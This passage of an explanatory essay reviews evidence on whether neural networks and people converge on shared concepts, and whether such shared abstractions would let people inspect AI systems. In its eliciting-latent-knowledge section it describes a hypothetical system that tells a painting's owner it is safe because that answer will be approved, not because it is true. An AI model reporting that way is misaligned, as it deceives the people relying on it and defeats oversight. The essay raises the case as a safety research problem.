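Networks with more layers are also more likely to get a high score by chance, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons, and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304.

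To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that they no longer matched, then repeated the calculation many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. They set the threshold for a real similarity at a score that unrelated networks would exceed at most 5% of the time. They then rescaled the scores so that the threshold became 0 and perfect agreement stayed at 1. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, a score of 0.5 would become (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

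They applied this to 1,024 pictures with text and 204 pairs of vision and language models, following the design of Huh and colleagues. For each measure, they calculated how closely similarity to the vision models tracked the language models' performance:

| Measure | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (linear version) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, another global measure | 0.89 | 0.39 |
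| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Most of the apparent global convergence therefore came from the size of the networks. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely on which inputs are close neighbours, but not on how far apart the inputs are. In a further test with video, the two larger video models similarly matched better language models more closely on neighbours, while the smaller ones seemed to limit the match whichever language model was used. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also reports that performance is linked to similarity only when similarity is measured by overlap between neighbours.

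Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present this weaker claim as refining the original hypothesis, not refuting it. They caution that nobody has a true scale of similarity to check the scores against.

This is moderate support for natural abstractions. Two networks that place photographs of beagles near one another have a common basis for a shared concept. But we can learn little about larger categories from a picture's ten nearest neighbours out of 1,024. Both networks could group beagles together while one places them near wolves and the other near sofas.

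### What else the networks have in common

The networks in these comparisons learned from data that people made. People photograph things that interest them and write captions about the features they consider worth mentioning. If human purposes shape both the pictures and the text, two networks can learn the same concepts from that data even if the structure of the world alone would not have led them to those concepts.

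The definition of the ideal representation makes this problem precise. As *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) explains, Huh and colleagues describe a world model in which the similarity between two events' representations matches their *pointwise mutual information*:

PMI(a, b) = log(P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))).

Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance. Suppose 10% of the pictures in a collection show a dog, 20% show grass and 8% show both. Dogs and grass then occur together four times as often as chance would predict, which gives 2 bits. In a collection of mostly indoor pictures, the figures might be 10%, 5% and 0.5%. Dogs and grass then occur together only as often as chance would predict, which gives 0 bits. Both collections come from the same world, but the ideal representation places dogs close to grass only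 in the first.

Proponents of convergence can answer that the differences will shrink as developers combine more kinds of data, such as satellite images, medical scans and protein structures, which would remove the peculiarities of any one collection. But people built the satellites and scanners and chose what to point them at, so more varied data would make the evidence stronger without making it independent of human interests.

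The shared data doesn't show that the hypothesis is false, because photographs also contain many regularities that nobody chose to include, such as the edges of objects. Many networks learn to detect edges, and there is a good mathematical reason to use edges to describe small patches of an image efficiently. Concepts such as "dog" are harder to judge, because no similar mathematical argument shows that every efficient system needs them.

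*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that networks' representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation. It objects that the underlying reality is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge to it. One could reply that they converge to the best representation of reality, but would then have to define "best", perhaps by naming the questions the representation should answer.

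*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a different problem. Suppose part of a network responds to dogs and also to foxes in poor light. That part could represent "dog" and make mistakes about foxes, or correctly represent "dog or badly lit fox". Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. Measures of how representations vary together can't determine which interpretation is right, because two networks with the same responses get a perfect score under either one. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need a more active, task-based analysis, which would bring the network's purpose back into the definition of its concepts.

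The effect of a purpose is also hard to separate from everything else that differs between networks. In the 2026 comparison, some vision models were trained to label pictures, others to fill in missing parts, and others to match pictures with captions. But they also learned from different collections of pictures, so a difference between them need not come from the training objective.

These objectives are also much broader than the score in Harwood's pixel game. A network has to learn about shapes, textures and the objects that usually appear together to fill in the missing parts of many pictures, and it has to learn something about almost every subject people write about to predict text. By the reasoning behind value equivalence, each of these objectives works like a long list of goals, so we would expect some agreement on either Wentworth's account or that of Grimm and colleagues. Agreement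 between such networks is therefore weak evidence about agents with narrow goals.

A cleaner test would train networks of one design on the same data and change only the objective. It would also compare networks with the same objective but different random starting weights, to measure how much networks differ even when their objectives match. If networks with different objectives were as similar as those with the same one, the objective would have little effect on what they represent. If similarity fell as the objectives became narrower, the results would support the critics for narrow agents and Wentworth for general ones.

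Networks trained on different objectives need to be compared with networks trained on identical ones, because those can differ too. In early work on whether networks learn the same features, Li and colleagues found several features that appeared in one network but not in others. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found that different training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently to new tasks.

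Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to take two elements of a *group*, such as the rotations and reflections of a square, and give the element that results from applying one after the other. Mathematicians can represent these elements as matrices in several standard ways. The networks learned different representations, in different orders, even when they had the same architecture and received the data in the same order.

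Sharing a world and a purpose was not enough to determine what these networks learned. This is a problem for a strong form of convergence, and also for the view that purposes explain most differences. However, a finite group has only a limited number of basic matrix representations, so even networks that learn different ones use representations from the same short, discrete list, which is what Wentworth expects of natural abstractions. The task is also tiny, and several solutions work equally well. A network that has to perform many tasks may have fewer equally good options.

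Chan and colleagues complained in 2023 that Wentworth's project still had no major empirical test, almost two years after he announced that he would test the hypothesis. He had developed much of the theory for that purpose, but they doubted that it had brought a major test much closer. They thought that research on the insides of neural networks was already making progress on the question.

Wentworth replied that he had many small pieces of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though some of it was not in a form others could check. He had run some fairly simple tests on small image networks the summer before, based on his earlier idea of information that survives over a distance. He said the details he had not yet worked out were the ones for which it is hard to know whether an experiment measures the right thing.

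The similarity studies answer only part of the complaint. They compare how networks arrange inputs, but Wentworth and Lorell's theory concerns latent variables that satisfy mediation and redundancy. A high score for shared neighbours doesn't show that either network contains such a variable. To test the theory, researchers would have to choose observables, find a natural latent between them, and check whether networks with different objectives all represent it.

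## How the concepts of people and AI models are compared

Two networks can agree with each other and still organize concepts differently from people, so researchers have to compare networks with people directly. They can read every number inside a network but can't do this with a person. Instead, they usually give both the same task and infer their concepts from the answers. In every such task, the experimenter chooses the question.

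### Which of three objects is the odd one out

A common task presents three objects and asks which is least like the other two. *VICE* (2022) gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Anyone who rejects the flamingo has in effect judged the suit and the car to be the most similar pair. The third object serves as context for comparing the other two. For example, *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) suggests that people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, which has more in common with milk.

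One widely used collection covers 1,854 everyday objects, which form about 1.06 billion possible triplets. A group of 12,340 people recruited online judged 4.7 million of these triplets, or about 0.44%.

Researchers then look for a small set of dimensions that would explain the choices. Each object i gets a list of numbers xᵢ, one per dimension. None is negative and most are close to zero. To get the similarity of two objects, one multiplies their numbers on each dimension and adds the results, which gives xᵢ·xⱼ. The predicted chance that someone pairs i with j and rejects k is

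P = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / (exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)).

A program adjusts the numbers until these predictions fit the choices as well as possible. People then look at the objects that score highest on a dimension and give it a name, such as "food-related".

For example, suppose tomato, milk and wine each score 1 for food, milk and wine also score 1 for drink, and a table scores 0 for both. When shown tomato, milk and the table, people should pair tomato with milk 58% of the time. If wine replaces the table, that falls to 21%, and they should pair milk with wine 58% of the time.

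The task doesn't tell people what kind of similarity to use, but the choice of objects still favours some questions over others. The task averages over contexts, much as Soto proposed averaging over observers and goals, and the list of objects determines how much weight each context gets. A list with more tools and less food would give people more reason to compare objects by what they are for.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) presented the 4.7 million triplets to two AI models in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. ChatGPT-3.5 received the name and a short definition of each object, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the number that earlier work had found for people.

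| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choices that the dimensions predict (chance is 33%) | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Best possible prediction, given how consistent the choices are | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects that the dimensions assign to the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human dimension | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |

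The first two rows show only that a few dozen dimensions describe each system's own choices well, while the last two are about human concepts. Neither model received the 18 categories, yet animals, food and vehicles formed separate groups in both models' choices.

The match between single dimensions in the last row is fairly loose, since a correlation of 0.4 means that one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. Du and colleagues also count 38 dimensions as shared by people and both models, but they required a correlation of only 0.2 for these, which corresponds to 4% of the variation.

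Some differences are in how finely people and models divide the same subject. The models had separate dimensions for vegetables, frozen treats and livestock, whereas people tended to treat vegetables and nuts as food. People also had dimensions for red, white, black and tubular things that the models lacked. ChatGPT received only definitions, which seldom mention colour, and this may partly explain why it lacked colour dimensions. However, Gemini received the photographs and still had no dimension for a specific colour.

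### Comparing two tables of similarities

In *representational similarity analysis*, a researcher picks a set of objects and makes a table for each of two systems, listing how similar every pair of objects is according to that system. The researcher then calculates the correlation between the two tables, without fitting any dimensions. The systems can be as different as a person and a network, because the method compares only their tables.

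An example with four objects shows how much the comparison depends on its details. Suppose a model represents each object by two numbers. The first is nonzero only for food and the second only for vehicles, and both are three times as large for red things as for yellow ones. A strawberry is then (3, 0), a banana (1, 0), a fire engine (0, 3) and a yellow school bus (0, 1). A person rates each pair of objects from 0 to 10, once for overall similarity and once for similarity in colour.

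Researchers commonly compute similarities from the model's numbers in two ways. The *cosine* depends only on the angle between two lists of numbers and ignores how strong the responses are, while the ordinary distance depends on both.

| Pair | Person, in general | Person, in colour | Model, cosine | Model, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strawberry, banana | 9 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| fire engine, school bus | 9 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
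| strawberry, fire engine | 3 | 9 | 0 | 4.2 |
| banana, school bus | 3 | 9 | 0 | 1.4 |
| strawberry, school bus | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.2 |
| banana, fire engine | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.2 |

The correlations between the person and the model, counting a smaller distance as a greater similarity, are:

| | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person's general ratings | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Person's colour ratings | −0.50 | −0.12 |

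The person and the model are the same in all four comparisons, but the results range from almost perfect agreement to clear disagreement. The similarity measure also changes which of the strawberry, the banana and the school bus is the odd one out. It is the bus when similarity is measured by cosine, as most people would choose, but the strawberry when it is measured by distance, because the banana and the bus are then the closest pair.

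How closely a model's concepts appear to match people's can depend on whether researchers measure them from the model's choices or from its activations. Du and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL, an open model that accepts images, on triplets drawn from 48 objects. Similarities derived from its choices had a correlation of 0.70 with people's, while cosine similarities between its activations had a correlation of only 0.42. For the language model Llama 3.1, the two figures were 0.51 and 0.49. Part of the gap for Qwen2-VL may arise because the activations came only from the part that processes images, while the whole model produced the choices.

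Changing the instruction can affect the comparison as much as changing the measure. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) derived similarities from lists of each object's features, from choices among three objects and from direct ratings of pairs. People's answers gave much the same structure on all three tasks, but those of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, did not. Even so, the structure from GPT-3's choices among three objects accounted for 80% of the variance in the structure from people's choices. A high score on one task was therefore poor evidence that the model had a single, human-like set of concepts behind all its answers. Newer models may well be more consistent, but testing this requires several tasks.

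### Making the same choice for different reasons

A single correlation doesn't show which concepts match, so Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) used the odd-one-out method in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*. They compared people's 4.7 million judgements with VGG-16, a 2014 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. VGG-16 can't answer questions, so they took its activations for 24,102 photographs of the same 1,854 objects. For each of 20 million triplets, they then calculated which image the network represented as least similar to the other two.

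The method produced 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. The overall correlation between their similarity tables was 0.55, so one table accounts for about 30% of the variation in the other. The best-matched pairs of dimensions had correlations of up to 0.80, and the correlations declined gradually across the remaining pairs. It took 40 of the network's dimensions to account for 95% of the overall agreement, so the agreement did not come from a small group of shared concepts.

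Two experts independently judged whether each dimension was about an object's appearance or its meaning. People's dimensions were mainly about meaning, while most of the network's were about appearance or a mixture of the two. Four other networks showed the same bias toward appearance. The bias was weaker in CLIP, which learns to match pictures with text.

Dimensions with the same name could also differ in content. People's animal dimension was high for all kinds of animals, whereas the network's was low for some animals and high for cages and wire mesh, presumably because these objects often appear in photographs of animals. This is a real example of the disjunction problem from the previous section, because the network's dimension matches "animal" on most photographs but might equally be "animal or cage".

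Mahner and colleagues then removed one dimension at a time to see which ones had influenced each choice. In a sizeable share of triplets, the person and the network rejected the same object for different reasons. As with the three coin tosses in the first section, their agreement on these triplets doesn't show that they would agree on a new question.

People seem to care mostly about meaning when compared with VGG-16, but they rely heavily on colour and shape when compared with the language models that Du and colleagues tested. Both studies used the same human judgements, so whether human concepts count as "semantic" or "visual" depends on the model they are compared with.

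### Categories and typical members

Another approach uses categories that psychologists have already measured. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised three classic studies from the 1970s, with 1,049 items in 34 categories such as birds, furniture and fruit. People in those studies had rated how good an example of its category each item was. An orange, for instance, is a very typical fruit and a squash is not.

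Shani and colleagues took the numbers that more than 40 language models use to represent each word and sorted the words into clusters with *k-means*, a standard method. They measured how much information the clusters share with the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The average was about 0.45 for the representations at a model's input and about 0.55 at its best layer. BERT, a small model from 2018, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Even lists of word statistics that predate today's language models did about as well. Learning which words occur together therefore seems to be enough to recover much of how people divide words into categories such as birds, furniture and fruit.

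The same representations matched people's typicality ratings poorly. Shani and colleagues compared the ratings with the cosine similarity between the representations of an item's name and its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird". The correlation was below 0.2 for most models, and even BERT reached only 0.38.

However, people were asked how good an example each item was, whereas the models were scored on the angle between their vectors for two words. A model could represent typicality in some other way and still rate robins above penguins when asked. The result also depends on the layer measured, since the layers that separated the categories best tracked typicality less well than the input layer did. Shani and colleagues needed access to the numbers inside each model, so their study doesn't cover the leading companies' closed models.

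Shani and colleagues also claim that the models' categories are more efficient than people's, which would suggest that human concepts serve purposes other than compression. They started from the information bottleneck but had no target Y, so they instead required the members of a category to be close together in the model's own representation. The models' categories came from k-means, which picks clusters to keep their members close together in that same representation. They were therefore almost bound to do better than human categories, so this result is weak evidence about what human concepts are for.

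### Linear maps

Researchers also compare models with recordings of the brain. People look at pictures in a scanner, which measures activity in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called *voxels*. For each voxel, a program finds the weighted sum of the numbers the model computes from the same pictures that best predicts the voxel's response. The researchers test this *linear map* on pictures they didn't use to fit it, and compare its accuracy with the highest accuracy possible given the noise in the recordings.

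This procedure tests whether some weighted sum of the model's numbers predicts the voxel. A feature can have very little weight in the model, because the map can increase it. In the example with four objects, adding the model's two numbers gives 3 for both red objects and 1 for both yellow ones. A linear map would therefore perfectly predict a brain region that responds only to colour, although the cosine between the same numbers doesn't depend on colour.

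Du and colleagues applied both similarity analysis and linear maps to brain recordings from four people who had viewed natural scenes. They compared the models' dimensions with those derived from human choices, which also predict brain activity. In similarity analysis, ChatGPT's dimensions did about 60% as well as the human ones, and Gemini's about 85%. With linear maps, ChatGPT's did 90% as well, and Gemini's nearly equalled the human ones. So ChatGPT's dimensions contained most of the relevant information, but it was weighted differently.

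The human data in such a comparison can also come partly from a neural network. *Distributed representations of behavior-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* used a version of CLIP to predict values of the 66 human dimensions for photographs that nobody had judged, such as one of a green apple where the original apple had perhaps been red.

A linear map can also be used to predict human judgements from a model's activations. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found that a map fitted to one set of similarity judgements made vision networks agree substantially better with people on two other sets. This fits the conclusion philosophers drew from the ugly duckling theorem, that judging similarity requires weighting some features more than others. The networks already had much of the information needed, and the human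 judgements supplied weights that also worked on the other sets.

The networks' representations of food and animals matched human judgements well, but their representations of royal and sports-related objects did not. A crown and a throne look nothing alike and are connected by a human institution, so it makes sense that a network trained on pictures would miss the connection. Critics of natural abstractions would expect such concepts to be the least widely shared.

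### How training changes the match

In that study, the size and design of a network had essentially no effect on its agreement with people. The training data and the objective mattered much more, but their effects are hard to separate. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* describes a cleaner comparison, using pairs of networks with the same design, training pictures and random seeds. One network in each pair learned to assign category labels, and the other learned to reproduce a language model's encoding of the scene. The second kind better matched people's similarity judgements of natural scenes. The objective was therefore the main remaining explanation for the difference, which supports the view that a system's purpose affects its concepts. However, the category-trained networks' poorer match may be due to a flaw in training on separate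 labels, which treats every pair of categories as equally different.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, show where this training leaves gaps. They collected new odd-one-out judgements at three levels. Some triplets contained three broadly different things, some contained three things from one category, and others tested where a category ends. They compared several vision networks with people, then retrained the networks on human similarity structure and tested them again:

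| Triplets | Before retraining | After retraining | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Things from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundaries | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

A network's score can be higher than the rate at which people agree with each other, because the researchers counted the majority's answer as correct and individual people often differ from the majority.

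Before retraining, most networks could tell categories apart, as many had been trained to do. But when comparing broadly different things, the worst network scored barely above the 33% expected from guessing. One network placed lizards near some plants and fruit because they had similar textures, colours and backgrounds. Its training had rewarded it for distinguishing lizards from plants and fruit, but not for placing them closer to other animals than to plants. This is consistent with the finding that different networks' representations match more on close neighbours than on larger distances.

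To retrain the networks, Muttenthaler and colleagues first fitted a "teacher" network to people's judgements of the 1,854 objects. The teacher then produced many artificial judgements about other photographs, and the other networks learned to imitate those judgements. After retraining, the networks represented lizards as more similar to other animals. Their uncertainty also became more like people's. When the things being compared were broadly different, the correlation between the networks' uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

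Retraining also helped with tasks that don't involve judging similarity. With only one labelled example per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and data set. On photographs chosen because they fool networks but not people, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. This is some evidence that the human arrangement follows real structure in the world, since it would be surprising if a mere quirk of our minds helped a network recognise things from a single example. However, people had defined the test categories, such as breeds of pets and kinds of scenes, so a more human arrangement had an advantage.

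### Newer models and new questions

Most of these figures describe systems that are several generations old, so they don't measure current models. Du and colleagues also tried GPT-4, on 2,171 triplets, and still found notable differences from people. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro on their three levels. Both performed about as well as the better vision networks did before retraining, or slightly better, and substantially worse than the retrained ones. The Gemini models therefore shared the small vision networks' weakness in arranging broadly different things. In February 2026, *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* still cited the results for ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 as evidence that models and people judge objects alike, so part of the case for agreement rests on those early models.

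Recognising objects also doesn't guarantee human-like vision in other respects. *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (University of Auckland, 2026) describes how researchers gave clinical vision tests to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The systems were excellent at recognising objects but bad at comparing line lengths or unfamiliar shapes. People find such comparisons easier than naming an object, but they rarely write them down, so the training data may contain few examples.

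Agreement was also limited when the question was about materials instead of whole objects. According to *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, GPT-4o and people made the same choice in 47% of triplets, where chance would give 33%. Some of the mismatch must come from disagreement among people, which also keeps agreement on everyday objects well below 100%. However, both GPT-4o and people tended to reject the same six of the 32 materials.

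Models can also learn a lot about the senses from text. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, sounds and other stimuli. The models' ratings correlated with people's in all six data sets. The ratings also reproduced the colour wheel and the pitch spiral, in which a note lies close both to its neighbours and to the same note an octave away. The spiral therefore fits both answers to Goodman's question about middle C.

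In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,442 words with human ratings. The models matched people on features that don't involve the senses or the body, did worse on sensory features, and did worst on features that concern movement.

These findings are compatible because the questions were different. Marjieh and colleagues asked how similar two colours are, while Xu and colleagues compared how strongly a whole concept involves each sense or part of the body. The missing colour dimensions in the study by Du and colleagues fit the same pattern. A language model may rate red as closer to orange than to green, yet not use colour when comparing a strawberry with a fire engine. Its agreement with people on one question is therefore a poor guide to whether it will give colour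 the same importance as people do in another.

Studies using very different methods provide good evidence that models and people divide everyday objects into similar broad categories. The evidence for agreement is much weaker for finer judgements, unfamiliar shapes and materials, and the relative importance of features. Differences in importance are compatible with Wentworth's hypothesis, since he expects minds to share a set of concepts but select from it differently. The match on broad categories doesn't show whether he or his critics are right, because nearly all these models learned from words and pictures that people produced.

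### Teaching people a machine's concept

AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, avoids this problem because it learned entirely by playing against itself. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier work nevertheless found human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. This is better evidence of convergence than agreement between systems trained on human data, although people invented the game and AlphaZero was trained to win it, which is also human players' goal.

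Schut and colleagues wanted to know whether people could learn concepts that only the machine had. To find each concept, they looked for the simplest direction in the network's activations that separated its chosen lines of play from worse ones. They discarded any concept that already seemed to be present in human games or that they couldn't teach to another AI system. For each remaining concept, they selected chess positions in which it was important.

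Four of the world's best players each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions with its calculations, then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each test had only 12 or 16 puzzles, four per concept. The percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 after it, and the fourth player solved just one more puzzle than before. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large overall gain if both sets of puzzles were equally hard, but the difficulty varied. Schut and colleagues also describe no control group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The players may have learned to guess what AlphaZero would do without grasping the concept,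 although their comments suggest some understanding.

One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. The player who studied it solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In one position, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop just to make the opponent advance a pawn. The advance created a small weakness that later made it worthwhile to sacrifice the queen. The player had chosen a more natural bishop move, but called AlphaZero's move clever after seeing the calculation, and could explain the idea using familiar concepts such as weaknesses and pawn advances.

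Another concept was using extra space on the board despite having fewer pieces. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected its move in a later puzzle, because the opponent could reply by trying to keep the extra material. Other players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something else. They could apparently think of the idea but gave it less weight than their usual principles.

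Schut and colleagues suggest that some of these differences come from different purposes. People have limited time and energy, so they often simplify a winning position to reduce the risk of a mistake. They may also choose a slightly worse move that a human opponent will find difficult. AlphaZero assumes perfect play from its opponent and gains nothing by winning quickly. These different purposes affected which concepts each side used, as the critics would predict, but the players still learned at least some of AlphaZero's concepts.

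That result supports Wentworth's claim that people can learn unfamiliar abstractions when they need them, but the conditions were favourable. The players were exceptional, could see the whole board, and already knew the rules and the goal. Schut and colleagues had also removed concepts that they couldn't teach to another machine, and their method finds only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network's activations. The study shows that people can learn some of a machine's new concepts, but not what proportion they could learn.

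## Whether shared abstractions would let people check an AI

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves could test themselves on new puzzles, because chess has fixed rules and one goal. But an AI system that gives medical advice or runs a business will eventually face situations that nobody thought to test. The people who rely on it need to know whether its concepts of "patient" or "harm" will still match theirs in those situations.

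If natural abstractions exist, an inspector can look inside the model for a concept she already has. If her concept and the model's both come from a short, discrete list, a close match on ordinary cases means that they are the same item, so they should also match on cases she never tried. In the three-coin example, an inspector who found a and b stored separately inside the model would no longer have to worry that it had stored only whether they match.

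Jenner suggested that an inspector could first use the mathematics to find a part of the model that is a natural abstraction, then look at a few inputs that activate it to see which abstraction it is. Starting from an arbitrary neuron wouldn't work, because a few examples may not distinguish "animal" from "animal or cage". *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* describes a similar hope. With a mathematical account of what nouns and verbs refer to, researchers would know what to look for in a network to check whether it uses the concept of a teacup, or of a teacup in free fall.

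### The abstraction thermometer

In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) wanted an "abstraction thermometer", a general algorithm that would reliably find the abstractions in an environment and write them in a standard format. Researchers could then compare those abstractions with what a network had learned.

He planned to develop it on simulated systems, where researchers know every detail and can calculate the abstractions directly. They would train various models on each system, record which abstractions each model learned, and try to prove theorems that explain the pattern. The same experiments would also test the natural abstraction hypothesis.

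Building the thermometer is still a goal. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes natural latents as a fairly low-level tool and predicts that everyday concepts such as "car" and "tree" will turn out to be structures built from several of them.

Wentworth also proposed a use for such an instrument, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Suppose a capable AI system contains a general search process, which takes a goal and looks for a plan that achieves it. Researchers would find this process and the system's internal concept for what they want it to pursue, such as "what the user intends", then aim the search at that concept. They would set the goal directly instead of hoping that training had produced the right one.

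The plan assumes that natural abstractions exist and that the AI has a search process that accepts new goals. Wentworth grants that either assumption could fail. He also expects that researchers would often have to build the target from several internal concepts and repeat the procedure during training. He thinks "user intention" is more likely than "human values" to be easy to express this way. He still wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* adds that a model may have only very fuzzy concepts of the things people care about.

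One commenter doubted that a search process built for one goal would work for another. The chess program Stockfish searches through possible moves, but it relies on shortcuts that only help with winning. Its tables of solved endgames would be useless if its goal were to have as many pawns as possible. In an exchange with a different commenter, Wentworth argued that search shortcuts often depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the target is a useful guide wherever the target is. He suggested that natural abstractions might be shortcuts of this kind.

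### A check in both directions

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem suggests a more modest check. Let C be a person's concept, and let A be a variable that an inspector computes from a model's activations and suspects of being the model's version of C. She could proceed as follows:

1. Choose two observables, X₁ and X₂, about which the person and the model make the same predictions.
2. Estimate the mediation error of A, which is I(X₁;X₂|A), and its redundancy errors, H(A|X₁) and H(A|X₂). Then do the same for C.
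3. Measure H(C|A), the uncertainty about the person's concept that remains for someone who knows the model's variable.
4. Measure H(A|C), the uncertainty in the other direction.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* illustrates the reasoning behind the check with a die. Alice thinks a series of numbers comes from rolls of a die with an unknown bias, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. X₁ is the first hundred numbers and X₂ the next hundred. If an inspector finds activations in Bob's network that mediate between the two batches, those activations must approximately encode the bias, perhaps along with much else. If she finds activations that she can estimate from either batch alone, the bias must approximately determine them, but they may contain less information than the bias does, such as only how often the die lands on 1 or 2. Activations that pass both tests contain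 approximately the same information as the bias.

The inspector needs to check both H(C|A) and H(A|C), where C is the person's concept and A is the model's. Suppose C has two equally likely values, "dog" and "cat", while A has four equally likely values because it also records whether the animal is indoors or outdoors. Anyone who knows A knows C, so H(C|A) = 0. Someone who knows only C still has to guess the location, so H(A|C) = 1 bit. The inspector can therefore read the person's concept from the model, but the model's concept includes a distinction that the person's lacks.

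A variable that stored the whole photograph would also get a perfect score if she measured only H(C|A), and so would a constant if she measured only H(A|C).

The errors from step 2 help to explain the extra bit. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are two photographs of the same animal, taken in the same place, and that they have nothing in common except the species and perhaps the location:

| | Mediation error of C | Largest redundancy error of C | Mediation error of A | Largest redundancy error of A |
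|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both photographs show the location | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first shows it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

In the top row, A is the natural latent, and the person's concept is too coarse to explain everything the photographs share. In the bottom row, C is the natural latent, and the model has kept a detail of one photograph. H(A|C) is 1 bit in both rows, so the inspector couldn't distinguish these situations using the translation scores alone.

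Small errors can also hide important disagreements. If A has only two values and disagrees with C in one case in a thousand, H(C|A) is only about 0.011 bits, however much that case matters, because entropy measures how often the concepts disagree and not the consequences. A system that searches hard for unusual plans may also encounter these rare cases far more often than the inspector did.

The check also requires the person and the model to make the same predictions about the observables, but any real person and model will differ slightly. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but they have no such guarantee for small differences in predictions.

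Nobody appears to have published the full check on a real network. Wentworth and Lorell's paper has no experiments on networks, and Wentworth's tests on small image networks used his earlier idea of information at a distance. *Model Alignment Search* comes closer to the translation steps. It learns invertible linear maps between the representations of two neural systems and uses causal tests to examine how their similarities relate to behaviour. However, it compares neural systems with each other and doesn't look for natural latents.

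### Eliciting latent knowledge

The theorem could be especially useful when a model has information that people lack. Suppose a mining company's AI system monitors thousands of sensors, and a manager wants to know whether a tunnel has flooded. If the system's latent variable mediates between the sensor readings, and "flooded" is redundant across them, then that variable determines whether the tunnel has flooded. The manager could in principle read the answer from it without looking at the sensors.

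Researchers call the problem of getting an AI system to report what it has learned *eliciting latent knowledge*. A report by the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, describes a hard version in which people think about the world in terms of solid bodies and fluids, while the system represents it in terms of atoms and empty space. The system's model may contain the answer to a person's question, but nobody knows how to translate it. A reader quotes this description in the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a 2024 essay by Wentworth.

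The theorem doesn't help when the sensor data don't determine the answer. A security camera pointed at a painting gives the same image if a thief takes the painting and leaves a perfect photograph in its place. "The painting is there" is therefore not redundant across the camera's images, though it is what the owner cares about. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's work pointed out that people often care about things that typical sensors don't determine.

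Asking the system doesn't solve the problem either. In the discussion of his essay, Wentworth imagined a system that takes an exam by predicting which answers the grader will mark as correct, without using the human concepts in the questions. Such a system could predict that the owner, who sees only the camera image, will approve of the answer that the painting is safe, and give that answer for that reason. Wentworth was playing devil's advocate and doesn't expect this to be typical, but good answers alone wouldn't rule it out.

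### Information that nobody can use

A perfect score in the two-way check doesn't guarantee that anyone can carry out the translation. Chan and colleagues give the extreme example of a *one-way permutation*, a function f that is easy to compute but has an exact inverse that is practically impossible to compute. If a person's concept is X and the model stores f(X), each determines the other, so both translation errors are zero, but an inspector who has only f(X) can't feasibly work out X.

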